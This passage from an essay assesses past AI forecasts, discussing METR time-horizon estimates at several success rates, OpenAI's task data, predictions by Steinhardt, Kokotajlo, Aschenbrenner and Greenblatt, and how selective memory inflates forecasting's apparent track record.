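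The slow growth is harder to dismiss, but it depends on the success rate. A logistic curve like METR's, drawn through OpenAI's figures for the two ranges of task length with 2.8 and 5.7 hours as their midpoints, gives these rough estimates:

| Success rate | Task length in March | Task length in October | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 1.6 hours | 5.7 hours | 3.6-fold |
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 2.6-fold |
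| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3-fold |

The task length at 50% success doubled in about five months, not far from METR's recent pace, while the length at 80% success barely changed. This pattern may explain why Naam and the forecasters reach such different conclusions. But two points cannot fix a curve precisely, and the bottom row extends the curve to tasks much shorter than any in the two ranges.

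Agents were getting much better at long tasks but kept failing a share of short ones. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, cites a rule of thumb from METR that is consistent with this. Of the tasks at a model's 50% horizon, the model always completes about a third, sometimes completes a third and never completes the rest. A company can run the agent several times on the tasks it sometimes completes, but it still needs people for the tasks the agent never completes.

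OpenAI's own version of the ECI shows how misleading it can be to convert benchmark scores into time horizons. According to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), the index had risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. At five points per doubling, the 80% horizon should have grown almost fourfold between March and October, but it grew only 1.3-fold. The same report says OpenAI cautioned that staff may have changed the tasks they delegate as models improved. If they handed over harder work of the same length, the success rates would understate how much the agents had improved, which would favour the forecasters.

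Neither METR nor the AI Futures Project appears to have replied to Naam in the days after his essay appeared. He concedes that both had already warned that benchmark times might differ greatly from times in real work. METR also found, in new tests released the same day as his essay, that models were weaker at judgement than at coding. The AI Futures Project had recently moved in the opposite direction from Naam, shortening its timelines in response to METR's report on the faster pace at Anthropic, according to thezvi's *Quickly, There’s No Time*.

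The results of an earlier Metaculus tournament with cash prizes were similar to Naam's data. According to an analysis published by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated other signs of progress, such as computing power and the number of research papers. But forecasts of real-world effects have sometimes been too low. One forecaster expected the annualised revenue of leading AI companies to reach about $17 billion by the end of 2025, and it reached about $30.5 billion. Companies can evidently earn a lot from agents that fail often, as long as people check the agents' work.

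### Did anyone forecast reasoning training?

A forecaster can predict a score correctly without knowing where the gains will come from. Steinhardt is unusual in having checked whether he had identified the sources correctly. In July 2022 he listed possible sources of improvement on MATH and guessed how much each might add. The next record came from OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step*. Most of the sources on his list had contributed to it, several by about as much as he had guessed. He had forgotten that larger models would also train on more data.

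About 8 points of the 18-point gain probably came from training that OpenAI intended only to make the model's solutions easier to read. Its researchers trained the model on its own step-by-step solutions, keeping only those that reached the right answer. This method is similar to reasoning training but simpler. Steinhardt had expected gains from step-by-step working, but mainly from better use of finished models rather than from training on their solutions.

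Two forecasters came closer to predicting the method. In his 2021 story, Kokotajlo imagined that in 2025 researchers would build a large pretrained model into a bigger system and use reinforcement learning to make the whole system good at tasks as an agent. In June 2024 Aschenbrenner suggested that a small amount of reinforcement learning might teach models to plan, check their work and correct their errors, so they could use far more thinking time. OpenAI released o1 three months later. Aschenbrenner had worked at OpenAI until that spring, so he may have been describing research he knew about.

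Neither predicted how much the method would raise any given score by a given date. The forecasters who did predict scores mostly extended trends, and could be right without knowing what would sustain those trends. The record therefore provides some evidence that well-informed people can foresee a method, but very little that they can calculate its effect.

Knowing the method did not guarantee a good forecast even one year ahead. In early 2025, when companies were greatly increasing reinforcement learning, Greenblatt thought there were reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress that year, for example an 8-hour time horizon by August (*My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, 2025). GPT-5's was 2 hours 17 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5 reached almost 5 hours in November and Claude Opus 4.6 about 12 hours the following February, so the example was three to six months early.

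Others made the opposite mistake and assumed that progress would have to wait for a particular method. According to Wiblin, much of the industry believed in October 2025 that AI could not do significant jobs without continual learning or some other major advance. Within two months, programmers were handing whole projects to Claude Opus 4.5, although he could see no progress on any of the supposed obstacles. He says his video explaining why experts' timelines had lengthened was perhaps "the worst-timed thing I've ever published". People who had extended the ECI's trend would have been less surprised.

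*AI 2027* forecasts a specific method, continual learning, for early 2027. Within months, it should be possible to check whether a system that uses it exists at scale and, if so, how much it has improved models.

### Which forecasts people remember

People graded *What 2026 Looks Like* in such detail largely because it already looked impressive. If 200 people had written similar stories in 2021, each with a 5% chance of turning out as well as Kokotajlo's, about ten would look remarkable today even if none of the writers had any special skill. Few people would still be reading the other 190. The fewer people who actually wrote such stories, the stronger the evidence that Kokotajlo's success reflects skill, but nobody knows how many did.

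A complete series of forecasts avoids this problem. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, ends with about ten predictions for the next year and grades them in the following edition. Of the 69 it made between 2018 and 2025, 33 were right, 13 partly right and 23 wrong. Counting each partly right prediction as half gives a score of 57%, compared with 67% for Kokotajlo's first three years. These scores don't show who forecasts better, because a forecaster can score well by predicting things that are likely to happen anyway. But a third of the report's predictions were wrong even though they looked just one year ahead, which suggests that the famous successes alone give too favourable a picture of forecasting.

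In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person was three to eight years away, although he later disputed the quotation. In October 2016 Elon Musk said that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, which did not happen. Both forecasts assumed that existing methods would soon work in the real world, and early progress made both sound plausible.

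Almost all the scored forecasts described here fall between 2021 and 2026, when AI improved quickly almost throughout. Anyone who predicted rapid progress for those years would have looked fairly accurate, whether they had examined the methods or were just optimistic. The forecasts are also not independent tests, because one event could affect many of them. Minerva's result made several forecasts of MATH scores wrong, and reasoning training raised scores on dozens of benchmarks. However many people made forecasts, five years contain only two separate periods of two and a half years in which to test them.
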